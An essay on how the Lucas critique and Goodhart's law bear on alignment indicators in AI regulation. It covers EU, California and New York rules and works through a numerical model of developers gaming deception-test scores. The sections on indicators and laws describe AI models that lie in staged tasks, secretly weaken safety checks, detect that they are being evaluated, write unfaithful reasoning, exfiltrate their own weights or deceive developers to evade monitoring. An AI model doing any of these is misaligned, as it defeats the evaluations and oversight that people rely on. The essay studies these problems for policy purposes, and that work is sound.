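# The Lucas critique and alignment indicators in AI regulation

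## Alignment indicators and the rules that rely on them

The economist Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that statistics gathered under one policy can be a poor guide to what will happen under another, because people change their behavior when the policy changes. This warning, known as the Lucas critique, matters for artificial intelligence because governments have begun to regulate the most capable AI systems, and a regulator would like to judge those systems by measurements such as test scores. The companies that build the systems know which measurements count and can act on that knowledge.

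Suppose that for several years evaluators give every new AI model the same deception test, made up of staged tasks in which lying to the user is the easiest way to succeed. Models that lie more often in the test turn out to cause more problems with deception after release. A regulator therefore considers a rule that would bar the release of any model that lies in more than 2% of the tasks. The record seems to support the rule, but all of it dates from a time when developers could release a model that had failed the test. The regulator can't tell from it whether a score below 2% would still predict few problems once release depended on the score.

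### What alignment is, and what stands in for it

*Alignment* is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), the EU's guide for developers of advanced models, lists "misalignment with human intent" among a model's *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in certain ways. It lists misalignment with human values separately. The two can differ, since a model that carried out every wish of a cruel user would satisfy that user's intent but violate other people's rights. Alignment here refers only to the match with intent.

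Developers train a modern model by adjusting an enormous number of numerical parameters until its outputs score well, not by writing its aims into it line by line. No one can yet inspect those parameters and reliably list what the model will pursue, so evidence of alignment has to come from the model's conduct, which is ambiguous. For example, a model with access to a company's accounts might honestly report an embarrassing loss because training instilled honest reporting, or because it has picked up signs that the accounts are a prop in a test. The transcripts could be identical in both cases. The last clause of the definition adds a further difficulty because it concerns behaviour that nobody is checking, and any observation of the model is a kind of check.

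*Real safety* is how a system behaves in actual use. Regulators ultimately care about this, but they can observe only some of it, and only after release, often only after harm. To decide about a release, they need earlier evidence. An *alignment indicator* is any observable quantity that someone takes as evidence of how aligned a system is, such as the lying rate in the deception test.

A driving test is a fair comparison for alignment indicators. The examiner watches perhaps forty minutes of driving and infers how the candidate will drive alone for decades. This inference works tolerably well, even though candidates know they are being watched, because for most of them the easiest way to pass is to learn to drive. If an easier way to pass became available, the examiner would learn much less from the same forty minutes.

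The Code calls the link between an indicator and real safety *external validity*. Developers' evaluations must have it, meaning that the results can serve "as a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer might demonstrate this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. This documentation covers differences that exist at the time of the test. Under a separate duty, developers must update a model's safety report when new developments later undermine the external validity of their evaluations.

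### The indicators in use in 2026

Behavioural tests are the most familiar kind of indicator. Evaluators give a model a task, plant an opportunity for misconduct and count how often the model takes it. The resulting rate is easy to put into a rule. In a deception test, the model might have to explain to a manager a trade it made using forbidden information. In a sabotage test, evaluators might have it write safety checks for another AI system, then look for checks it has quietly weakened. Samwald and colleagues give examples of methods, including simulations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can study it.

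Other measures use a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can set up a model to make honest and dishonest statements, record its activations as it does so, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two kinds of statement apart. They then run the probe on new conversations. The indicator is the probe's output, which does not depend on how honest the model's words appear. Under the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to a model, including its activations where appropriate.

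Many current models also write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A person or a second AI system can search these steps for signs of a plan to mislead. They can reveal an intention that is not apparent from the final answer, provided that they reflect the computation that produced the answer. The Code lists "unfaithful" chains of thought, which do not reflect that computation, as an undesirable propensity that developers might try to prevent by filtering their training data. It also gives reasoning that has become harder for humans to read as an example of something to report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

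Incident reports record what went wrong in actual use, or nearly did. Signatories of the Code must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. They must also analyse the root cause, including the outputs that led to the incident. Of the four kinds of indicator, incident reports are the most closely tied to real safety, but they arrive last and cover only incidents that someone notices and that are reportable by law. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be. The number of reports can therefore fall because models are safer or only because fewer incidents qualify as reportable.

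Developers often publish alignment tests and tests of dangerous capability in the same document, but the two measure different things. A capability test measures what a model can do, such as finding a way into a secure computer network or helping with a biological weapon, while an alignment test measures what it tends to do. One success proves a capability, but no number of honest answers proves that a model will never lie. On a capability test a low score is reassuring, so the main worry is that a model performs below its real ability. Evaluators respond by drawing out its best performance with extra tools, computing time and further training. This doesn't help with an alignment test, where a high score is reassuring and the worry is that the model behaves better than it would elsewhere.

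Capability and alignment testing overlap. Samwald and colleagues count a model's ability to detect whether it is being evaluated as a capability, but that ability also affects how much any alignment test is worth. Methods for testing capabilities are also unsettled. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, EU requirements leave developers so much discretion over biological-risk evaluations that the results are hard to compare across companies. If so, tests for deception will probably be even less uniform, because deceptive answers are harder to specify than dangerous biological ones.

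### What the rules make of them

The EU's rules come closest, among those now in force, to tying a release decision to an alignment indicator. The AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and developers can show that they do so by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission reports in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board have confirmed the code as adequate for this purpose, and lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's obligations by evaluating models, restricting access to them and imposing fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

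Every signatory must assess four risks. Alignment falls under one of them, "loss of control", which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The developer must define measurable tiers of severity for this risk. The tiers must refer to capabilities and may also refer to propensities. A developer could therefore define a tier by capability alone, such as whether a model can copy itself to a new server without help, and leave alignment out.

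The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, using its tiers or other criteria, and may release the model only if it is. The decision must take evaluation results into account and include a safety margin. A low rate of lying in a deception test can help justify release, but the Code contains no maximum rate, and the developer chooses the test. The developer must also state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

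One provision does resemble a pass mark, because it ties an exemption to benchmark scores. A developer can skip some duties, including the use of outside evaluators, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must meet other conditions. The score requirement only makes sense for capability tests, because it treats a lower score as safer.

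Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. The objection seems right as a description of the Code, though the Office is active. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop on model evaluations shows that the Office is still collecting expert advice on how to test the most advanced models.

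The two American state laws rely mainly on publication. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, the framework must describe the thresholds that the developer itself uses. New York's similar *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The thresholds in these developers' frameworks concern whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". Enforcement of the New York law begins in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

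New York and California both treat some deception by a model as a reportable event. The definition of a "critical safety incident" in the RAISE Act, and in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, includes a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. Failing a deception test therefore does not trigger a report on its own, but deceiving the developer in ordinary work may.

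An alignment score becomes binding on a large developer if the developer writes it into its own framework, because New York may fine the developer up to $1 million for a first failure to comply with that framework and up to $3 million for each later one. However, the developer chooses the score and can revise the framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days, which is a reason to expect modest thresholds or none. The RAISE Act also has a section on rulemaking authority, so regulations might later add a threshold that the statute lacks, if that authority extends that far.

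At the federal level, Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the White House accord of 29 September 2026 as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which adds that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding. The commitments concern how a company supervises itself, and much of their content is undecided. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, gave 31 January 2027 as the date for minimum standards on internal controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assurance services and so stands to gain from strict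 accreditation, but the question is reasonable because an outside auditor needs a standard to audit against.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three congressional proposals, none of them law, that would go further. Each would set up evaluations under a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would place government evaluators inside the companies. An official who must approve or refuse a model will need grounds for the decision, and a score on a deception test is an obvious candidate.

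Neither the EU Code nor either state law sets a pass mark for alignment. The accord's standards are unfinished and the bills are only proposals, so the critique mostly concerns rules that are not yet written. But alignment results can already help a developer justify a release under the Code, and a company can bind itself to a score through its own framework.

An indicator that tracked safety when no rule relied on it may stop tracking it once a rule does, because developers will then have a reason to change how they produce the score. A regulator cannot tell whether this will happen from the past record of scores and safety alone, however closely the two matched.

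## How the problem was found in monetary policy

Economists ran into this problem in the early 1970s. The Bank of England reformed the rules for British banks partly because its economists had found a stable statistical relationship between money, incomes and interest rates. The relationship broke down within about two years. Charles Goodhart, one of those economists, summarized the experience in one sentence in 1975. A year later, Robert Lucas published a general argument that explains why such relationships fail and, in some cases, by how much.

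### The Bank of England's money equations

After Britain devalued the pound in 1967, it needed support from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which set limits on how fast credit could grow. The IMF calculated these limits by putting forecasts of incomes and interest rates into a *demand-for-money equation*, which predicts how much money people and companies will want to hold. Many British economists doubted that any such equation was reliable. As Goodhart recalls in *Whither Now?* (1997), the Bank of England had no resident expert in monetary theory at the time, so it asked Goodhart, who was on a two-year secondment from the London School of Economics, to check.

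People hold more money when incomes and prices rise, because they spend more, and less when other assets pay higher interest. A demand-for-money equation quantifies these tendencies. It is a *reduced-form relationship*, a correlation that economists estimate from past data without modelling the choices behind it. *The importance of money* (Goodhart and Crockett, 1970) reported results suggesting that the relationship was quite stable for both narrow money (M1), which people keep mainly for making payments, and broad money (M3), which also includes deposits that earn interest.

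The finding mattered because the authorities had limited lending by the main banks almost continuously since 1939. If the demand for money was predictable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the money supply through interest rates alone, without telling each bank how much to lend. Bank officials already disliked the lending ceilings, which held back efficient banks and pushed borrowers towards other lenders. They used Goodhart's work as one argument for abolishing the ceilings.

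The Bank of England's *Competition and credit control* (1971), a consultation paper of 14 May, proposed that the ceilings end and that the largest banks give up their cartel, under which they all paid the same rate on deposits and charged agreed minimum rates on loans. Every bank would instead hold certain safe assets worth at least 12½% of its deposits, and the Bank would rely more on changes in interest rates. The new system was running by September.

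The equations used to support the reform covered years in which the cartel kept the difference between lending and deposit rates constant, as Goodhart explains in *Competition and Credit Control* (2014). Because that difference never changed, its effect could not be measured, and more data from the same period would not have helped predict what would happen once banks were free to change it. The Bank nevertheless told the Treasury that imposing ceilings had produced no statistically significant effect on M3, and that removing them should therefore produce none either. Goodhart later judged that the prediction about removing them might have been true if the cartel had stayed.

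Some people inside the Bank expected problems. In February 1971 Goodhart predicted a considerable jump in lending to individuals and warned that M3 would become misleading after the reform. He drew on a forecast from the available British data and on a colleague's study of a similar reform in Canada in 1967. He recommended watching M1 instead and considering whether to keep a power to cap the interest rates banks offered on deposits. The version that went to the Treasury weakened the advice about M1 and left out the suggestion about the cap.

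### What happened to the forecasts

Once the cartel ended, the big banks began to compete for large deposits. For the first time, they issued certificates of deposit in their own names. These are tradable receipts for money left with a bank at interest. The value of certificates held by the private sector outside the banks rose from about £420 million in the third quarter of 1971 to £1,470 million at the end of 1972. At times banks paid more for deposits than they charged their best customers for loans, so a company could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money in another. This "round-tripping" increased both lending and M3 without anyone spending more.

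In March 1972 the Bank still trusted its equations. Lionel Price, an economist there, concluded in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1972) that they were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Two years later the Bank published a much less confident study, *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), in which Hacche estimated new equations on data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters.

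In the equations, the money people want to hold depends on real income, prices and interest rates, and each quarter they close a fixed fraction of the gap between what they hold and what they want (about 36% for M3). The forecasting test was lenient because Hacche supplied the actual values of income, prices, interest rates and the previous quarter's money stock, and each forecast was only one quarter ahead.

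Over the ten quarters, M3 grew by about 75%, companies' holdings of it by about 100%, and M1 by only about 20%. The equation for M3 predicted too little growth in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was more than twice the equation's standard error, which should happen about one time in twenty if the relationship still holds. The largest error for companies' holdings, in the third quarter of 1973, was more than 11%, over five times the standard error. The M1 equation had only two significant errors. The equation for individuals' holdings of M3 worked well until early 1973 and then failed too.

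Hacche attributed the failures mainly to the reform, and the pattern of errors supports this. M1, which excluded the deposits that banks were now bidding for, stayed close to its forecasts. The largest errors were in the forecasts of money held by companies, which had most of the large deposits. Broad money had also surged in Canada after its 1967 reform. Goodhart agrees that the reform explains much of what happened, though he accepts that monetary policy was far too loose during the boom of 1972 and 1973. The boom alone can't explain the errors, because Hacche's forecasts already used actual incomes and interest rates.

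Other economists argued that the demand for money had not changed and that the authorities had simply created more money than people wanted. Hacche asked why, in that case, the surplus had not appeared in M1, and why companies that supposedly held unwanted money were borrowing so heavily. These are good objections, but they do not show that the old relationship was ever as solid as it looked. In Price's equation, a 1% rise in real income would eventually raise individuals' holdings of M3 by about 2.3%. Hacche's estimate, from revised data and a different method, was 0.9%. A later Bank article, *A transactions demand for money* (1978), concluded that the earlier studies had probably had too little data to identify a strictly stable relationship. Some of the failure may therefore have been ordinary statistical error that the reform exposed.

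Adding new data helped only partly. Hacche extended the estimates to the end of 1972 and included the interest rate on certificates of deposit from late 1971. The new equation for companies' holdings fitted better, but it predicted too much growth in four of the next five quarters, and its estimate of the long-run effect of income had doubled. Hacche cautioned that data from five quarters under the new rules might mostly reflect the transition to them.

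At the end of 1973 the government wanted slower monetary growth without higher interest rates. Goodhart proposed penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, a scheme that became known as the "corset", and M3 growth soon slowed. Goodhart thought that much of the earlier growth had been artificial and meant little for the real economy. Inflation then rose to more than 25%, and many commentators concluded that M3 had been the right measure to watch. People could still disagree about whether M3 predicted inflation, even after everyone accepted that the equation for M3 had failed.

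### Goodhart's law

The Reserve Bank of Australia invited Goodhart to a conference in Sydney in 1975. His paper, *Problems of Monetary Management*, contained a joke that became known as Goodhart's law: an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for the purpose of control. He had noticed that money equations were performing badly in most developed countries, and that in almost every country the worst failure involved the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 review by the Reserve Bank of Australia, reports similar evidence from Andersen, who found that targeted measures of money behaved differently from untargeted ones in each country.

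Luck can explain part of this pattern. Goodhart writes in *Goodhart's law* that central banks naturally chose the measure that had so far had the most stable relationship with incomes. Anyone who picks the best performer from several noisy relationships should expect it to do worse afterwards, because its record was partly luck. This would happen even if nobody changed their behaviour. The effect can't explain the size or timing of the British errors, but it is a reason not to count every disappointing indicator as a case of adaptation.

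The British case also differs from the popular idea of Goodhart's law, in which people manipulate a number because someone is judging them by it. M3 was a target of sorts, since the Bank and the Treasury had been following unpublished objectives for the money supply since 1971, according to *Britain's Money Supply Experiment, 1971-73*. But the banks had no reason to care about the national total, which rose as a side effect of their competition for customers. The relationship failed because the reform had changed what banks could profitably do, and it would probably have failed even if nobody had been trying to control M3.

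The best-known version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is a 1997 paraphrase by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities. It is stronger than the original because it leaves out "tend to" and so allows no exceptions. Goodhart can hardly have believed this version, since he advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which, as the newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* notes, introduced modern inflation targeting.

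Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is closer to the popular idea. It holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Versions of it date from 1969. Campbell was concerned with indicators such as school test scores, where the people being assessed help produce the figures and can gain from improving them.

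### Lucas's argument

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists built large statistical models of the American economy, many of which implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Economic theory suggested otherwise. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the models could not settle the question, even if they fitted the past perfectly, because of how economists used them. He claimed little originality for the point, which earlier economists, including Jacob Marschak, had largely anticipated.

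He began by writing down the standard method:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, including output and prices, x(t) is policies and other outside influences, and e(t) is random shocks. F is the general form of the equations, which economists choose in advance. θ (theta) is a list of fixed numbers that they estimate from past data, such as how much consumption rises with income. To evaluate a policy, they put a new path for x into the equations, leave θ unchanged and calculate what happens to y.

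The difficulty is that the numbers in θ reflect people's forecasts of policy, as well as their tastes and the available technology. The equations in F describe how households and companies behave, which depends partly on what they expect. For example, a company deciding whether to buy a machine has to guess future prices and taxes, based on how they have behaved and what it knows about the government's plans. Anyone who keeps θ fixed while changing the policy therefore assumes that people will go on expecting the old policy after the government has replaced it.

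Consumption is the simplest case. Suppose households spend a fixed share of what they regard as their lasting income, which they estimate by averaging past incomes. An economist who observes them for years will find a reliable equation linking spending to past income. The government then announces that it will pay each household an extra $1,000 a year indefinitely. Households that understand the announcement immediately raise their spending by the full share of the $1,000. Because the equation relies on past income, it counts most of the first payment as a windfall and predicts a smaller rise that builds up over several years. The prediction eventually becomes accurate if the payment stays constant, but Lucas showed that it can stay wrong by a constant proportion indefinitely if the payment grows every year.

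His replacement describes policy as a rule:

x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), e(t))

The new symbol λ (lambda) stands for the settings of the rule, such as how strongly the central bank raises interest rates when inflation increases, and η(t) stands for random departures from the rule. A change of policy is now a change in λ. It alters the path of x directly, as in the standard method, and it also alters θ, because people revise how they behave when they learn that the rule has changed. The economist therefore has to estimate the function θ(λ), which gives a different set of numbers for each rule, rather than a single set of numbers.

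Calculating θ(λ) requires an account of how people form expectations. Lucas used the economist John Muth's idea of *rational expectations*, under which the probabilities people have in mind match the actual ones. He claimed that outsiders can predict how people will respond to a policy only when the outsiders and those people understand it in the same way. He denied that the assumption gave people an unnatural ability to work out a new policy immediately.

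Goodhart accepts that people will not make the same systematic mistake forever, but he calls it "ridiculous" to suppose that everyone knows the true model of the economy. People learn slowly and copy one another, which can lead to sudden shifts that no rational-expectations model would predict. This objection weakens Lucas's method for forecasting what θ will become. It weakens his criticism of the standard method much less, because that criticism requires only that expectations change in some way when policy does.

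### The investment tax credit

One of Lucas's numerical examples concerns a tax credit for companies that buy equipment, which the United States had introduced in 1962. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how such tax changes affected investment. Lucas considered their work the best of its type, but it assumed that companies treat every tax change as permanent. A credit meant to fight recessions is deliberately temporary, so that companies buy equipment sooner.

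The effect is easiest to see with a machine that costs $100. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%. With no credit, a company that buys the machine pays $100, forgoes $14 in interest and has equipment worth $85 a year later, so owning the machine for the year costs $29.

Now suppose the government offers a 10% credit, so the machine costs $90 and the interest is $12.60. If companies believe the credit is permanent, they expect the machine to be worth only $76.50 after a year, because anyone could buy new equipment at the same discount. The yearly cost falls to $26.10, a saving of $2.90. If companies expect the credit to disappear next year, they expect the machine to be worth the full $85, and the yearly cost falls to $17.60.

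Expectations also matter in years without the credit. A company that expects a discount next year has a reason to wait, because equipment bought today at full price will soon compete with cheaper equipment. If the credit is certain to arrive next year, owning a machine this year costs $37.50 rather than $29. Investment in Lucas's model rises in proportion to the fall in this cost when the credit comes on:

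| What companies expect | Yearly cost, credit off | Yearly cost, credit on | Fall in cost | Effect relative to a permanent credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit never expected, but permanent once it arrives | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 | 1 |
| Credit off for five years on average, then on for one | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 | about 4.5 |
| Credit on every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 | about 7 |

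If p is the probability that a credit now in force will continue next year and q is the probability that one not in force will begin, the effect of switching the credit on is proportional to 1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ), where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate of depreciation. A permanent credit that nobody foresaw has p = 1 and q = 0, which gives r + δ, or 0.29. A credit that is frequent but always temporary has p = 0 and q = 1, which gives 2 + r − δ, or 1.99, about 7 times as large. A credit that lasts one year and is then off for five years on average has p = 0 and q = 1/5, and its effect is about 4.5 times that of the permanent credit.

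These ratios are rough. Lucas assumed that companies adjust fully within a year and acknowledged that more realistic delays would probably make the 4.5 somewhat smaller. The figures also compare years with and without the credit under a rule that companies already understand, so they do not measure the effect of introducing the rule. Still, they show that an error about expectations can change an estimate several times over. Unexpectedly, the standard method made the policy look too weak, because companies that adapted to a temporary credit responded to it more strongly.

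### What changes in the Phillips curve

The dispute over inflation was about the *Phillips curve*, a pattern in data from many countries in which high inflation came with low unemployment and high output. Lucas built a small model in which this pattern appears even though no government can exploit it for long.

In the model, producers sell in many separate markets, and each sees only the price in its own market. When that price rises, a producer can't tell whether demand for its product has increased, which would justify producing more, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. It therefore assumes that some fraction of the surprise reflects real demand. Adding up all the producers gives:

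output above trend = θβ × (actual price level − expected price level)

The slope has two parts. β (beta) is how strongly producers respond when they believe that their own relative price has risen. It depends on such things as how easily they can store goods and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Lucas saw no reason for β to change with monetary policy. θ, which here is a single number, is the fraction of a price surprise that producers attribute to their own market:

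θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

τ² (tau squared) measures how much prices vary between markets, and σ² (sigma squared) how much the general price level varies around what people expect. A government that makes demand more erratic raises σ² and so lowers θ. For example, if the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If policy then becomes more erratic and σ² triples, θ falls to one quarter, and the same price surprise raises output by half as much as before. The slope that an economist estimated under the calmer policy would be twice the correct one.

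Average inflation also matters, because it affects the expected price level. Suppose inflation has averaged 2% for years, varying randomly from year to year. Output will be higher in years when inflation reaches 5%, so the data will seem to show that higher inflation reliably raises output. If the government then aims for 5% every year, people will come to expect it, and output will return to trend because 5% inflation is no longer a surprise. The old data don't show this, because expected inflation hardly changed during the period they cover.

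In this model β is *structural*, meaning that it stays the same when monetary policy changes, while θ and expected inflation do not. A regression on past data recovers only the product of θ and β, so an economist who wants to predict the effect of a new policy needs a theory to separate them. Lucas had already compared countries in a 1973 article to test the prediction that more erratic demand changes the slope.

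### Forecasts, rules and the difference from Goodhart

Lucas accepted that the large models forecast the next few quarters well, and he expected them to improve. Forecasters regularly re-estimated their equations, made little use of data from before 1947, and adjusted the equations by hand when recent errors all ran in one direction. In effect, they treated θ as drifting and tracked it. A model maintained this way can be accurate for the next quarter and still contain no information about the long-run effects of a different policy, so its forecasting record is no evidence that it can evaluate policies.

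Lucas also did not think policymakers could rely on the drift being slow, because some changes move θ immediately. When a government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, households know that their long-term income has barely changed, so they keep spending much as before. A forecast that assumes the usual response to lower income will be wrong straight away.

Lucas's conclusion about policy follows from the second pair of equations. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people discover the new pattern gradually and nobody can predict how θ will move. If it announces a rule, explains it and keeps to it, there is some hope of working out θ(λ) in advance. Only the effects of known, stable rules can therefore be compared quantitatively. Policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond, he wrote, "must take the latter into their confidence".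 He noted that this does not prove that rules work better than the judgement of officials. A skilled official might do better than any rule, but nobody could establish this beforehand from data.

Economists often treat Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique as the same idea, and Goodhart thinks they share a core. But he described his law as a throwaway line based on limited observation, without the deeper analysis behind Lucas's argument. Under Goodhart's law, regularities tend to fail when they are used for control, but one can't tell from it which ones will fail, how far or in which direction. Lucas supplied a mechanism from which one can sometimes calculate the relationship's new value, as he did for the tax credit. Goodhart's law is broader in one respect, because it also covers the authorities. Once they have announced a target, they have a reason to show that they have met it, and may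 overlook manipulation by the firms they supervise.

Lucas's method would have been hard to apply in Britain in 1971. In his terms, ending the cartel was a change in λ, and the Bank needed to know how the demand for M3 would behave under the new rules. Its records covered only years when the cartel was in force, so it would have needed a theory of how banks compete for deposits, or evidence from a country that had already made a similar reform.

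## The argument worked through for AI developers

A regulator considering a pass mark for a deception test is in much the same position as the Bank of England in 1971. The regulator has no data collected under the new rule, so it needs some account of how developers choose what to work on. Even a crude account is enough to show where the old statistics become inaccurate and by how much.

Lucas used λ for the settings of the policy rule. Here λ is what a developer gains from one more point on the test, which is nothing if nobody looks at the score and a great deal if release depends on it. The decision rules are the developers' choices about how much of each kind of work to do at a given λ. Lucas used θ for the numbers estimated from past data. Here θ is the slope and intercept of a reduced-form relationship, the line that predicts real safety from the score.

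Developers can raise a score in two ways. *Safety work* makes the model behave better in actual use, which also raises the score. *Score-specific work* raises the score without making the model safer. Suppose the test always asks a model to explain a forbidden trade to a manager by email. A developer could train the model on thousands of similar emails until it confesses every time, but the model might still lie to a hospital about a dosing error. Much real work does some of both, but treating them separately is helpful.

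### An example with numbers

The example below is an illustration. Its numbers are arbitrary and chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates for any real company. A higher score means less lying in the test. Each developer chooses an amount s of safety work and an amount g of score-specific work. Real safety equals s, and the score also depends on luck, e:

score = s + g + e

The developer chooses s and g to make the following as large as possible, on average:

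ms + λ(s + g) − s²/2 − g²/(2k)

In the first term, m is the developer's own concern for safety, whether it comes from conscience, fear of lawsuits or customers who notice problems. The second term is the reward for the score. The last two terms are the costs of the two kinds of work, and each cost rises faster the more of that work a developer does. The parameter k is the ease of gaming, so a developer with a high k can raise its score with little effort.

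A developer keeps adding safety work until the next unit costs as much as it brings in. That unit costs s and brings in m + λ, so s = m + λ. The next unit of score-specific work costs g/k and brings in λ, so g = λk. When λ is zero, the developer does no score-specific work.

Suppose that m has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4 across developers, that luck has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, that k has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1, and that the three are independent. Before the rule, safety is m and the score is m + e, so both average 5. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of safety and score divided by the variance of the score, which is 4/5, or 0.8:

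predicted safety = 1 + 0.8 × score

The slope is below 1 because a high score is partly due to luck. This is a relatively good indicator, since 80% of the variation in scores comes from real differences in safety.

Now the regulator introduces a rule that makes each point worth 2. Average safety rises to 7. Developers also do 3 units of score-specific work on average, so the average score is 10. The old line predicts a safety of 9 from a score of 10, which is 2 too high. The variance of scores has also grown from 5 to 9 because developers game the score to different degrees, so a line fitted to the new data would have a slope of only 4/9.

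| Reward per point (λ) | Average safety | Average score | Safety predicted by the old line | Slope of a new line | Share of score variation due to ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.67 | 17% |
| 2 | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0.44 | 44% |
| 4 | 9 | 15 | 13 | 0.19 | 76% |

The slope is 4/(5 + λ²), and the old line's average error is λ. These formulas are a simple version of Lucas's θ(λ). Uneven gaming flattens the line much as erratic monetary policy flattened his Phillips curve.

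For decisions about a single model, the change in slope matters as well as the average error. A regulator who wanted a safety level of 7 would conclude from the old line that a score of 7.5 was enough. Once the rule is in force, a developer that scores 7.5 has an expected safety of about 5.9, and an expected safety of 7 requires a score of 10.

### What follows from the example

Real safety rose from 5 to 7 even though the indicator became much less informative. The rule rewarded safety work as well as score-specific work, and developers did more of both. The average score rose by 5 points, which overstates the real gain of 2. But anyone who judged the rule by the indicator's falling accuracy would abolish a rule that had improved safety.

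The improvement depends on the assumption that the two kinds of work have separate costs. If they compete for the same staff and computing time, score-specific work may crowd out safety work. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar shift, in which agents move effort from what an evaluation misses to what it covers. A rule's effect on safety also depends on how strict it is and which companies it covers. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a minimum safety standard and find that a weak one can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a general model for particular uses. A stronger standard that also covers the model's original developer can improve both safety and performance. Whether a rule makes AI safer is therefore a separate question from whether its indicator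 stays accurate.

Gaming makes the score less informative only because some developers can game it more easily than others. If k were 1.5 for every developer, each would add the same 3 points. The average score would still be 10 and the old line would still predict 9 instead of 7, but the slope would stay at 0.8 and the ranking of developers would be as reliable as before. The regulator could correct the predictions by subtracting 2 from each. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) reaches the same conclusion in a closely related model. There, a decision-maker observes a person's natural action plus their gaming ability multiplied by the strength of the incentive, and no information is lost if everyone has the same gaming ability. In that model, though, the incentive produces only gaming and no real improvement.

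Unequal gaming can give the less safe of two developers the higher score. Suppose the more careful developer has m = 7 and k = 0.5, and the less careful one has m = 5 and k = 2.5. Leaving luck aside, they score 7 and 5 before the rule, which is the right order. At λ = 2, the more careful developer has a safety of 9 and a score of 10, while the less careful one has a safety of 7 and a score of 12.

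As the reward grows, a regulator can learn less from the score about safety and more about the developer's skill at raising scores. Frankel and Kartik establish this result more generally in *Muddled Information* (2019). In the example, safety and skill account for equal shares of the variation in deception test scores at λ = 2, and by λ = 4 skill accounts for most of it.

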